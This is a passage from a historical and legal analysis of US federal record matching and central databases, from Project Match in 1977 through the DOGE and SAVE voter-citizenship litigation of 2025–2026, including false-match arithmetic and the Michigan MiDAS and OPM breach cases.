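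The commission's main technical complaint was that nearly the whole act applied only to records that met the definition of a "system of records". By 1977 a computer could easily find people by description instead of by name or number. The commission's example was a request to "list all blonde, female Executive Directors of Federal Commissions", which probably described one person. Lance Hoffman and William Miller had identified their imaginary lawyer in the same way. The commission wanted Congress to drop the definition and let people see any record about them that an agency could find without unreasonable effort, but Congress kept the definition.

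The commission could also compare the act's actual cost with the 1974 forecast. Agencies spent about $29 million before the act took effect and $37 million in its first year, less than a fifth of the annual cost that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had predicted.

The commission thought that the agencies involved should not make some decisions, including whether to transfer records to one another. Two months later, HEW announced a project that depended on such transfers.

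### Project Match

HEW wanted to find federal employees who were improperly receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash welfare program with over 10.5 million recipients. The HEW Office of Inspector General's *Annual Report* (1979) describes how Project Match worked:

1. States sent HEW tapes of their August 1977 welfare rolls. Twenty-six took part at first, and most of the others joined later.
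2. HEW compared the tapes with records of 4.8 million federal civilian employees and service members, and found more than 33,000 apparent matches.
3. The employing agencies supplied payroll details. HEW dropped people who earned little or had left the government, which reduced the list to about 18,900.
4. State welfare agencies reviewed these people's eligibility.
5. HEW referred the worst cases to federal prosecutors. These were employees who earned at least $10,000 and had improperly received more than $2,000.

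By March 1979 the states had reviewed 14,352 cases:

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 9,607 | 67% |
| Overpaid | 3,066 | 21% |
| Ineligible | 1,644 | 11% |
| Underpaid | 35 | 0.2% |

By then, federal prosecutors had indicted 52 people, and state and county prosecutors had filed 22 complaints. Investigators were still looking at about 1,000 cases.

Most people on the list had done nothing wrong, since a poorly paid federal worker with children could lawfully receive welfare. The tapes also came from different dates. The civilian payroll was from March 1977 and the military one from October, so someone who left a federal job in April and went on welfare in June would have appeared on both lists. Most of the military cases involved recruits who had been dependents in a family on welfare before they enlisted. HEW had some warning of this. After a first run in the District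 of Columbia produced over 1,700 matches, Jacobson (1977) told personnel directors in *Project Match*, a Civil Service Commission memo, that many of these employees would prove entitled to their benefits and that the names needed thorough review before anyone revealed them or took action.

### Why a small error rate produces many false hits

If the unreviewed cases turned out like the reviewed ones, and HEW was right to drop the hits it dropped, about 6,200 of the 4.8 million people, or one in 770, were improperly on welfare or overpaid. The other 26,800 or so hits were false alarms. The match wrongly flagged only 0.56% of everyone else, but because that group was so much larger, false alarms outnumbered real cases by more than four to one.

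HEW's earlier pilot program shows how much this depends on whom an agency searches. According to Time, the pilot compared the department's 6,000 Washington employees with the welfare rolls and got 216 hits, including 77 people who were ineligible and 39 who were overpaid. The pilot wrongly flagged 1.7% of the other employees, three times the national rate of false alarms. But more than half its hits were right, because improper payments were about 15 times as common in this group.

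The inspector general concluded that selective matches should concentrate on large cities with many low-paid federal workers. This would have made the hits more accurate, but an employee's chance of being investigated would have depended partly on earning a low salary and living in a large city.

HEW put the first-year federal savings from this match and a related comparison of state welfare rolls at $7.9 million, against a federal cost of $2.2 million. That cost left out spending by the states, which did most of the reviewing but also expected to save money. In *Computer-Aided Techniques against Public Assistance Fraud*, a study for the Justice Department, Fischel and Siegel (1979) criticized estimates that counted computer time but not the staff needed to check the results. They had not yet found solid evidence that matching was cost-effective.

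### The legal ground for the match

*Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how government lawyers found exceptions to the Privacy Act's consent rule. The Civil Service Commission's general counsel objected that the government had not collected the records to detect welfare abuse and had no evidence against any particular employee. The commission released its tape anyway, arguing that HEW could have obtained the information under the Freedom of Information Act. The Defense Department published a new "routine use", the exception for uses compatible with the records' original purpose. The act did not cover states, so they could hand over their welfare rolls.

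The Justice Department advised against notifying employees, reasoning that Project Match was a law enforcement program. Opponents replied that this was inconsistent with the claim that it was a routine use. OMB defended the project to a member of Congress but conceded that deciding whether two purposes were compatible was "ultimately largely a matter of judgment". The Defense Department wrote its new use only when HEW asked for the tape, although congressional staff had hoped in 1974 that agencies would plan such uses in advance.

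### The growth of matching and the 1986 assessment

OMB issued guidelines in 1979 that allowed a match only if its financial benefits significantly outweighed its costs and any harm to individuals. OMB never disapproved a match. In 1982 it dropped the requirements for a cost-benefit analysis and for advance notice to Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the number of matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. Agencies were also using matches for purposes such as finding federal employees who had defaulted on student loans.

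The share of hits that agencies could confirm varied widely:

| Match | Records | Hits | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department employees collecting unemployment benefits | 22,000 | 98 | about 10% |
| Federal employees and retirees wrongly receiving veterans' compensation | 15 million | 5,166 | about 23% |
| Current and former federal employees behind on student loans | 10 million | 46,860 | 100%, according to officials |

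The student loan match was probably the most reliable because agencies only had to determine whether a person owed the money, which was simpler than working out whether that person qualified for a benefit.

In 1982 Massachusetts compared its welfare rolls with bank records and found about 600 people with more savings than the rules allowed. About 160 of them received notices ending their benefits. More than 110 of these notices were based on mistakes, such as a wrong Social Security number or an account that held money in trust for a burial.

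The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that new technology had "eroded the protections of the Privacy Act". The act relied on people to monitor their own records, which was already hard when agencies exchanged one file at a time. Now agencies exchanged whole record systems, and people seldom learned of a match unless it led to questions about them. Agencies also assigned few staff to Privacy Act work. Of 100 agency offices that answered a question about staffing, 33 had less than one full position for this work and 34 had one.

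The assessment's strongest claim was that matching, networks and the Social Security number were quickly creating a "de facto national database" on most Americans. The Senate committee behind the Privacy Act had warned of the same thing in 1974. The phrase fairly described what agencies could do, as they were steadily removing the disorder in their records that had once protected people's privacy. No single file held all this information, and OMB's guidelines told agencies to return or destroy the tapes they had matched, although nobody checked that they did.

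The assessment cited a study of four state and county matching programs whose benefits were 1.2 to 2.7 times their costs, although the researchers had chosen programs that worked well. Only 3 of 37 agency offices that took part in matching said they had compared costs and benefits beforehand.

### The 1988 amendments

Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. It covers matches that agencies use to check eligibility for federal benefits or recover benefit debts, and matches of federal payroll and personnel files. The main requirements are:

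- **A written agreement.** The agencies must set out the purpose and legal authority for the match, the records they will use, the savings they expect, and when they will destroy the results. Each agreement lasts up to 18 months, with a possible one-year extension. It goes to Congress at least 30 days before it takes effect, and the public can ask for a copy.
- **Verification.** An agency may not cut or deny benefits because of a match until an employee has independently confirmed the information. This includes checking how much money was involved, when the person had it, and whether the person could actually use it.
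- **Notice.** The agency must tell the person what it found and normally allow at least 30 days to contest it. It can act sooner to protect public health or safety.
- **Review boards.** Each agency that takes part needs a Data Integrity Board of its own senior officials to approve agreements and review matches every year. The board normally needs an analysis showing that the match is likely to save money. If it refuses, the agencies can appeal to the director of OMB.

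These rules would have caught the mistake about the burial account in Massachusetts, because its owner could spend the money only on a burial. In 1990 Congress weakened the verification rule by letting the boards waive the independent check for data on federal benefit payments when they had good reason to think the data accurate.

The act exempts several kinds of matching, including matching for tax administration, security clearances, and criminal investigations of named people. It also exempts research and statistical matches that agencies will not use to make decisions about individuals. The National Data Center's proponents had wanted to do this kind of matching, so Congress left the activity that had caused alarm in 1966 largely outside its new rules.

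Section 9 addressed the old fear directly. It provides that nothing in the amendments authorizes any agency to establish "a national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals" from other agencies' record systems, or to link agencies' computerized record systems directly. This rule only limits how the 1988 act can be interpreted, so an agency can still build such a data bank if another law allows it.

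The review boards did little to restrain matching. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Computer Matching* (1993) that the boards had not refused or canceled any match as a result of the new process. It found no evidence that they considered the privacy requirements when deciding whether to approve a match, and said agencies were not giving proposals "full and earnest reviews". Like the agencies under the original Privacy Act, the boards were judging their own departments' projects. The amendments' rules on verification and notice still protected people, whether or not a board ever turned down a match.

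### The National Directory of New Hires

Officials had wanted a central file for years because matching separate tapes was slow. HEW planned a National Recipient System that would list everyone on AFDC, and GAO's *Review of the National Recipient System* (1979) put its cost at about $38 million over five years. In the mid-1980s, GAO studied a national wage file. *Central Wage File* found that all 41 states that collected quarterly wage reports could send copies on tape, and that the file would be feasible and relatively cheap. GAO also noted privacy concerns.

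Congress created a file of this kind in the welfare reform law of 1996, mainly to collect child support. HEW's successor, the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the National Directory of New Hires, which began operating in October 1997. Employers must report each new employee's name, address and Social Security number to their state, generally within 20 days, and the states pass the reports on to the directory. The directory also holds records of quarterly wages and unemployment claims. The department compares it with a national list of child support cases and tells the states where parents who owe support are working, so that the states can have employers deduct the support from the parents' pay.

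The case for a single file was strong. A parent could escape a support order by moving to another state or changing jobs, and quarterly wage reports were often too old to help find them. A central file requires only one connection per state, whereas direct exchange among all fifty states would have required 1,225 pairs. The drawback is that the directory records nearly everyone who takes a job with an employer in order to find the minority who owe support.

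Congress listed in the statute who could use the directory and for what purposes, and later required the department to delete entries after two years. This was much clearer authority than agencies had claimed for Project Match. New uses also needed approval from Congress, which in 1999 let the Department of Education search the directory for people who had defaulted on student loans.

The statute also allows research, but only for purposes related to welfare or child support and only on data without personal identifiers. Economists would therefore lack the numbers needed to link the directory's wages to another agency's records, as Ruggles and his colleagues had hoped to do.

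## Central federal databases, 2001 to 2026

Congress created the National Directory of New Hires in 1996 and listed who could use it and for what purposes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department began research on a system that could search almost any file, and most members of Congress first learned of it from newspapers.

### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds long-range military research, opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. He was an awkward choice to run a program that needed the public's trust, because a jury had convicted him of lying to Congress about the Iran-Contra affair, although an appeals court had overturned the conviction.

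The office's main program, Total Information Awareness, was based on the idea that terrorists must travel, rent rooms and buy materials, and that these steps leave records. Poindexter's analysts would imagine an attack, work out which transactions it required, and search government and commercial records for people whose transactions fit. Unlike Project Match, which had looked for people who appeared on two particular lists, this search would have looked for a pattern of mostly ordinary behavior, with very few real plots to test it against.

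False alarms would have been a much bigger problem than they were for HEW. If 1,000 plotters lived among the country's 290 million people, and the search caught all of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag about 290,000 innocent people, or 290 for each plotter. That error rate is less than a fifth of Project Match's.

Poindexter's office also paid for privacy research, which the National Data Center's planners had never done, including software to hide names from analysts until an authorized person released them. The New York Times described the program in November 2002, and its columnist William Safire wrote that Poindexter had a budget to compile computer dossiers on 300 million Americans. Early in 2003 Congress barred the department from using the system on Americans without congressional approval. The department renamed the program Terrorism Information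 Awareness, and Congress closed the office that September.

Congress took ten months to close the office, and did so by withholding money in a spending law rather than by enforcing the Privacy Act. But a classified part of the same law let intelligence agencies keep some of the tools for use against foreign targets. In 2006 National Journal reported that at least two parts of the program had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency.

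### What a person can recover

The Supreme Court limited damages under the Privacy Act in two decisions during this period. *Doe v. Chao* (2004) arose after the Labor Department put coal miners' Social Security numbers on hearing notices sent to other miners, their employers and their lawyers. One miner testified that this had upset him badly, but he had no other evidence of harm. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that his testimony was not enough for even the minimum award.

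*FAA v. Cooper* (2012) began with a computer match in which investigators compared the records of about 45,000 pilots in Northern California with Social Security's disability rolls. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had told Social Security that he had HIV but had hidden it from the Federal Aviation Administration. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement, then sued the agencies for sharing his records. The trial court agreed that they had violated the Privacy Act. The Supreme Court held, 5 to 3, that the act's term "actual damages" covers only financial losses, so Cooper could recover nothing for his distress.

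Under these decisions, people usually cannot recover damages, since few can show that a disclosure cost them a particular sum. But the majority in *Cooper* suggested in a footnote that people might get a court to stop a violation under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. Most of the important suits of 2025 and 2026 used that law.

### The order on "information silos"

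In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that Elon Musk led in practice, and told agencies to give it access to their systems. On March 20 he signed an order to eliminate "information silos". According to the ACLU (2025), agencies had to give officials chosen by the President or by agency heads "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records". Trump also told agencies to seek data from state programs that receive federal money. The order's last section makes it subject to existing law, so it could not override the Privacy Act.

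The government said it wanted to stop fraud and waste, and both are substantial. GAO estimated in 2024 that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. An agency that can't check another agency's death records may keep paying people who have died. Citizens also have to give the same facts to several offices. These were good reasons for sharing particular data, but the order covered all unclassified records.

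The main disputes that followed stood like this in early December 2026:

| Matter | Records linked or opened | Authority the government relied on | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE and personnel files | Records on millions of federal employees | Executive orders of 2025 | A New York court has ruled the disclosure unlawful but has not set a remedy |
| DOGE and Social Security | Records on nearly everyone with a Social Security number | The same orders | The Supreme Court allowed access in 2025; a Maryland court is looking into possible violations of its earlier orders |
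| SAVE | Immigration records, Social Security records and state voter lists | March 2025 order on elections; 1996 immigration law | Available for use while the government appeals |
| State voter rolls | Unredacted state voter lists and immigration databases | Civil rights and election laws | A federal court has struck down the policy |
| State citizenship lists | SAVE and other federal records | March 2026 order on elections | Facing a legal challenge |

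### DOGE and the need to know

The government relied on the Privacy Act's exception for an agency's own employees, arguing that DOGE staff assigned to an agency were its employees and needed wide access to find waste. The plaintiffs, mostly unions, disputed both points.

The government did well in court at first. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled 2 to 1 against unions that wanted to keep DOGE out of records at the Treasury, the Department of Education and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The majority noted that the unions had to win several separate arguments: that they had suffered an injury, that the agencies had taken a final action, that no other law offered a remedy, and that DOGE did not need the records. A plaintiff with a 70% chance on each of four independent points would have a 24% chance of winning all four.

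The New York case, brought by federal employees' unions against OPM, ended differently. In October, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) reported that the court had found OPM's disclosure of millions of records unlawful. Trujillo wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs. The decision was a final judgment on whether OPM broke the law, so it deserves more weight than the 2025 ruling, which only addressed who was likely to win. The plaintiffs still want the court to make DOGE staff delete any copies they have, according to *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (Federal News Network, 2026). In a separate Washington case, a judge refused to reconsider a decision that let a proposed class action over employees' data proceed (Law360, *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration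 Bid*).

In the spring of 2025, Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland barred DOGE from Social Security records that identified people, though she allowed it some anonymized data. The Supreme Court lifted her order that June, over three dissents. In August, Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that DOGE staff had copied the agency's master file, with data on more than 300 million people, to a cloud server that lacked independent security oversight. The agency replied that it knew of no breach.

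In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to Hollander, saying that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved, and that one of them had signed an agreement about voter data with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results. These admissions are stronger evidence than the complaint because they hurt the government's own case. Hollander then let the plaintiffs gather evidence on whether DOGE had disobeyed her orders, and refused to rescind that decision, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. Nobody has shown publicly that an outsider obtained the master file, but Borges's allegation describes the risk in central files that Lance Hoffman and Arthur Miller pointed out around 1970.

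### How the expanded SAVE works

Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) program in 1986 to let agencies check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. More than 1,300 federal, state and local agencies use it, according to the Privacy Security Academy's *Data DOGE Danger* (2026). Agencies generally had to look up one person at a time by immigration number. Since most citizens born in the United States don't have one, SAVE had little to do with them.

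In March 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to help election officials check voters' citizenship, and told Social Security to make its data available. On May 22 DHS opened a version of SAVE that accepts Social Security numbers and whole lists of people. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) and the trial court's opinion in the same case describe how it works:

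1. An election office uploads a spreadsheet of voters' names and birth dates, with full Social Security numbers or the last four digits.
2. SAVE sends the list to Social Security, which compares it with its master file.
3. Social Security tells DHS whether the name, birth date and number match, and whether its records show the person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state supplied only four digits, DHS gets the full number for its own records.
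4. If the voter may not be a citizen and has an immigration number on file, SAVE searches other federal systems, and a person may review the results.
5. SAVE reports that the voter is a citizen, gives another status, or asks for more information.
6. After any answer other than "citizen", the state must ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

Steps 1 and 3 make SAVE more than a search tool, because a state that knows only four digits of a voter's Social Security number gives DHS enough information to obtain all nine.

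Most errors come from the master file. Naturalized citizens don't have to tell Social Security about the change until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit, so the file may still list them as noncitizens. The agency considers its citizenship data accurate for its own programs but possibly out of date for anyone else's. In internal documents from 2025, DHS staff acknowledged "shortfalls in data accuracy" and said the new system did not comply with the Privacy Act.

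The government told the Supreme Court that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,270, as possible noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). In Travis County, Texas, an investigation found that a quarter of the people SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship. If that share held for all 28,635, about 7,200 would be citizens who had already supplied proof. Other flagged voters may also have been citizens, and the government has not published an error rate.

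This is a better record than Project Match's, in which four out of five hits were false. But the overpaid employees in Project Match at worst had to answer questions about a benefit, while Texas canceled the voter registrations of some League of Women Voters members, one of whom had to call election officials several times and register again.

### The case against SAVE

The League, its state affiliates and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in September 2025. On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for them in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). She found that the new system violated a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act, and two parts of the Privacy Act:

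- **Disclosure without consent.** The agencies called the sharing a routine use. Sooknanan held that Social Security had collected the data to decide who could work and who could have benefits, and that checking voters was not compatible with that purpose. The government also argued that Social Security issues its numbers rather than collecting them. She answered that a number attached to a person's name is a record like any other.
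- **Public notice.** DHS opened the system in May 2025 but published no notice until the end of October, after the plaintiffs had sued. Social Security's notice came in November. Both agencies asked for comments on a system that was already running.

The Privacy Act's remedies don't include an order to stop a disclosure, so Sooknanan relied on the Administrative Procedure Act over the government's objection, citing a 1988 appeals court decision and the footnote in *Cooper*.

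She also traced the Privacy Act to the data center. Her opinion quotes Carl Kaysen's 1967 testimony that the center would probably identify people by Social Security number, and it quotes the committee reports that warned of "de facto national data banks". I think she relied on this history more than the text of the law allows. Congress never wrote the warning into law, and the 1988 clause on a national data bank only limits how to read that year's amendments. Her findings on routine use and notice don't depend on the history.

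In its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (July 2026), the government argued that state officials, not DHS, had caused any harm to voters, and that no law stopped the government from telling states whether it could verify a voter's citizenship. On September 4 the D.C. Circuit refused, 2 to 1, to suspend the ruling, largely because the government had raised its main arguments too late. Martinez (2026) reports in *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database* that by then a federal judge in Florida had ordered DHS to restore the same features for four states that had sued separately.

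In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, an unsigned order of September 25, 2026, the Supreme Court sided with the government. The justices accepted that a naturalized citizen in Louisiana with an outdated Social Security record had probably suffered an injury that let the League sue. But they thought the suit would probably fail because, under a 1996 immigration law, no agency or official may restrict another from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship or immigration status, "notwithstanding" any other federal law. The majority reasoned that Congress must have allowed DHS to request and receive that information, despite any limits in the Privacy Act.

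Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by the other two liberal justices, replied that the 1996 law restrains officials, not other laws such as the Privacy Act. The majority called this distinction illusory. Jackson's reading is closer to the text of the 1996 law, but the majority had a fair practical point, since an official who refuses to share data because of the Privacy Act is restricting the exchange. Jackson also criticized the majority for not weighing the harm to citizens whom SAVE wrongly flags.

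According to the Supreme Court's docket for the case, *No. 26A308* (2026), the suspension lasts until the appeals are over. The Court has predicted the outcome but has not decided the case.

### Voter rolls and citizenship lists

Citing federal civil rights and election laws, the Justice Department has separately tried to get states' complete voter lists, including information that states don't publish, and has sued states that refused. Courts have mostly ruled against it. A federal court in California did so early in 2026, quoting the Privacy Act's history. In June, an appeals court rejected the department's attempt to get Michigan's list (Harding, 2026, *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls*).

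In October a federal judge struck down the Justice Department's whole policy of comparing state voter lists with immigration databases and pressing states to remove voters (CBS News, *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*). The ruling also stops the department from using lists that states had handed over willingly as part of the program (Rivas 2026, *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*). So in late 2026 the Justice Department could not run its own national comparison, although a state could send its voter list to DHS through SAVE.

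In March 2026 Trump signed a second order on elections, directing agencies to use SAVE and other federal records to make a list of adult citizens in each state. The lists were due 60 days before an election. After that deadline had passed, NPR reported that officials were still working on them. EPIC (2026) sued on September 1, calling the lists a "master database" of citizens.

### Whether a master database exists

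There is no public evidence of one file that combines everything federal agencies hold on each person. SAVE comes closest. It can find nearly anyone with a Social Security number, but it covers identity, citizenship and death, not income, health or taxes. Sooknanan called it a centralized database. That description fits the lists states have uploaded and the numbers DHS keeps, but Social Security's master file remains at that agency, where SAVE queries it.

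The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, considers this difference less important than it sounds. In July 2026 it published *What Is a Database?*, a technical guide to consolidation. According to MeriTalk, the group found serious risks to privacy, civil liberties and security whether agencies put records in a single database or use a federated model, in which a common system searches records that stay where they are. Westin and Baker's critics could have made the same point in the 1970s, since an official who can search ten files from one screen doesn't need to merge them.

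The two designs still have different weaknesses. A thief who copies a central file gets everything in it. In a federated system, an agency can cut its connection and keep its own log of searches, but an official with permission to search every agency's records can learn as much as that thief. SAVE has some of the weaknesses of both designs because its searches leave copies behind.

The center accepts that limited, targeted sharing can reduce paperwork, improve services and prevent fraud. According to StateScoop, the center is concerned that federal agencies are now also consolidating data that state and local governments have traditionally held, and it advises governments to consider when consolidation does more harm than good. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Is Using Americans' Sensitive Data* goes further and calls the result a "digital watchtower". The evidence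 supports the more cautious criticism. Agencies have opened many files to new users, often without the notice the law requires, but the government has also lost several of these cases, and nobody has shown that it can look up all of a person's records in one place.

Bills in Congress would move the law in opposite directions. In June 2026 the House passed anti-fraud bills that would mingle hundreds of data sources, according to EPIC's *Fraud-focused bills passed by House follow 'DOGE playbook,' privacy experts warn* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who led the opposition to Total Information Awareness, introduced a bill in 2025 to update the Privacy Act's definitions, tighten its exceptions and strengthen its penalties. Representative Lori Trahan's 2026 proposal also aims to update the act for searchable data. A clear rule on whether the 1996 immigration law overrides the Privacy Act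 would probably matter as much as any of these changes, because better definitions won't help a plaintiff if another statute overrides the whole act.

### The National Secure Data Service

The economists' original idea has also returned in a much more cautious form. In 2016 Congress created the Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking to study how the government could use its own records to learn which programs work. Like Richard Ruggles, the commission complained in its 2017 report that researchers could get some useful data only after long negotiations with each agency. It unanimously recommended creating a National Secure Data Service.

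The service would link files temporarily for approved projects and keep no permanent collection, which makes it closer to Edgar Dunn's service center than to the archive that Ruggles and Kaysen wanted. It would also have the legal protection that Raymond Bowman hoped for in 1966. A 2002 law on statistical confidentiality, which Congress strengthened in 2018, bars agencies from using data they collect under it for anything but statistics. An official who willfully discloses such data can go to prison for up to five years.

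Modern methods also answer a question that the 1966 hearings left open, which is whether researchers can match records without passing around names and numbers. One method works like this:

1. Two agencies agree on a secret key.
2. Each runs its Social Security numbers through the same formula with that key, so that a given number always becomes the same meaningless code.
3. Each sends the service only the codes and the facts the project needs, such as work history or investment income.
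4. The service joins records whose codes agree, runs the analysis, and deletes the linked file.

This would have let Ruggles's economist compare steady and irregular workers without any Social Security numbers in the linked file. The protection depends on keeping the key secret. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so anyone who has the key can compute the code for every one of them on an ordinary computer and match the codes back to the numbers. The codes also don't protect a person whose combination of facts is unusual enough to identify them.

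Congress has so far paid only for a trial. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the National Science Foundation's statistical center to run a demonstration project and authorized $9 million a year for it through fiscal 2027. Prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1965, so Dunn's early budget of $3.6 million to $5.2 million a year would now be about $36 million to $52 million, or about four to six times the trial's authorized budget. The trial has tested matching methods and services that agencies could share, but researchers can't yet bring it questions that need linked federal data.

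The Supreme Court's order on SAVE may also affect statistical records, because the 1996 law applies to citizenship information held by any agency, and some statistical agencies ask about citizenship. The justices did not discuss statistical records, and a court could well decide that the confidentiality laws protecting them prevail, especially those that Congress passed after 1996. But the majority's reasoning contains no exception for these records.

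The demonstration's authorization ends in September 2027, and Congress has not created a permanent service.

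## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Sixty years after Representative Gallagher's hearings, most of the predictions made at the time can be checked. The fairer way to do this is to list who predicted what, decide what would have to happen for each prediction to be true, and then compare it with what happened. Writers often instead quote a line from the 1960s that sounds right today, which leaves out the forecasts that failed.

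A forecast counts as right only if events took roughly the course the forecaster described. If the forecaster gave a date, an event after that date counts as late. Gallagher's warnings about errors, insiders and intruders concerned the center, but they apply to any large file, so they can be tested against what happened with other files. His prediction that the center's purpose would change cannot be tested this way, because nobody built the center.

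| Forecast | What would make it true | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher, 1966: a statistical center would turn into a store of dossiers | Officials use the center's records against named people | Nobody built it; indirect evidence from the 1940s census and the Nordic countries | Untested |
| Baran, 1966: connected computers could threaten privacy without a center | Agencies routinely combine records from separate systems | Computer matching since 1977; SAVE | Right |
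| Gallagher, 1967: errors would harm people | People lose money or rights over a wrong record or a false match | Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015 | Right |
| Gallagher, 1967: insiders would misuse files | Staff read or leak records without permission | Snooping and leaks at the IRS | Right |
| Gallagher, 1967: intruders would reach files from a distance | Outsiders copy records over a network | The 2015 theft of federal background checks | Right |
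| Gallagher, 1966: computers would never forget | Old records go on counting against people | Long-lived background files, but legal time limits on credit reports | Partly right |
| Miller, 1971: people would avoid lawful politics | Lawful activity drops once people know about surveillance | Less reading on sensitive subjects, but large protests | Partly right |
| Westin, 1968: storage would stop limiting files | Anyone can afford to keep 20 pages on every American | One hard drive is enough | Right |
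| Westin, 1968: everyone would have four master files by 1975 | The four files exist by then | His own 1972 study found no such consolidation | Wrong |
| Armer, 1968: computers would record most payments by 1975 to 2000, and large cash payments would look suspicious | Both happen by 2000 | Cash and checks were still common in 2000 | Right, but late |
| Herman Miller, 1968: census records were unlikely to be disclosed or misused | No disclosures after 1968 | None known since 1947, but at least one before | Right so far, on faulty evidence |
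| Dunn, 1967: a statistical system would tempt few officials | Investigators seldom ask for its records | Several requests in the 1940s | Partly right |
| Kaysen, 1967: linked data would improve knowledge of society | Research that separate files could not support | Nordic registers; American studies since the 2010s | Right |

The critics forecast the general dangers of large files well. But the only two forecasts in the table with dates, Westin's on master files and Armer's on a payment network, were both wrong about the timing, so the undated ones may look more accurate than they are.

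Armer's forecast came closer to what happened. Americans still wrote about 42 billion checks in 2000, but cash now accounts for only about one consumer payment in seven, and businesses must report cash payments of more than $10,000 to the government.

Westin's 20 pages on every American would fill 6 to 10 terabytes, depending on how full the pages are. A single hard drive can now hold three times that. Such a drive costs a few hundred dollars, or well under a thousandth of a cent per person.

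### Errors: Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. Most of the fraud findings were made automatically.

One cause of error was the comparison of quarterly records with weekly ones. Suppose a worker earned $10,400 over eight weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other five weeks of the quarter. The employer reports only the quarterly total. Spread evenly over 13 weeks, it comes to $800 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden $800 in each of the five weeks. (Australia's welfare agency made a similar mistake with yearly tax records and wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people for debts.)

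Accounts of the case often give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from a review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The state's full review, in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 cases that people had not appealed:

| Who made the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
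|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer flagged the case | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 fraud findings, or 70% of the cases, were reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The system had often identified real overpayments but wrongly classified them as fraud. Michigan could add a penalty of four times the overpayment, so someone who owed $1,000 for an honest mistake could get a bill for $5,000.

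Investigators did much better than the computer alone, although they may have received different kinds of cases. Nearly half of their findings were still wrong. In 1988, Congress had required an independent check for federal matches, partly to prevent this kind of harm.

The state took people's wages and tax refunds, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). When lawyers challenged the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. The lawsuit took more than eight years. In 2019 the state's supreme court limited it to people from whom Michigan had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2022), which announced a $20 million settlement. About 3,000 people qualified, for an average of roughly $6,700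 each before legal fees. The state had separately begun refunding $20.8 million to people whose findings it reversed.

### Intruders and insiders

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that intruders had copied its background investigation files. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, they took the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people, about 7% of the population (Hackett 2015, *Massive federal data breach affects 7% of Americans*). Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were their spouses or partners. The files could include details of a person's finances, mental health, relatives and acquaintances, as well as notes from investigators' interviews. About 5.6 million contained fingerprints. In a related theft, intruders took personnel records on 4.2 million people, most of whom were also in the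 investigation files.

A House committee's staff found signs that intruders had been on OPM's network as early as 2012. OPM had kept such poor logs that the country "will never know with complete certainty" what they took, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Paul Baran had told Gallagher's subcommittee in 1966 that a system should record the source of every request. Officials suspected China, which would want such files to identify American officials and find their weaknesses rather than to open credit cards in their names. The government's main remedy, credit monitoring, does little against espionage.

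The stolen files were intelligence records, which the center was never supposed to hold. The breach is still evidence against Richard Ruggles's hope that centralizing files would protect them better, because one group of intruders got the background checks of people across the government from OPM's collection. Intruders have continued to get into federal systems. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) confirmed a breach of an unclassified system for open-source intelligence.

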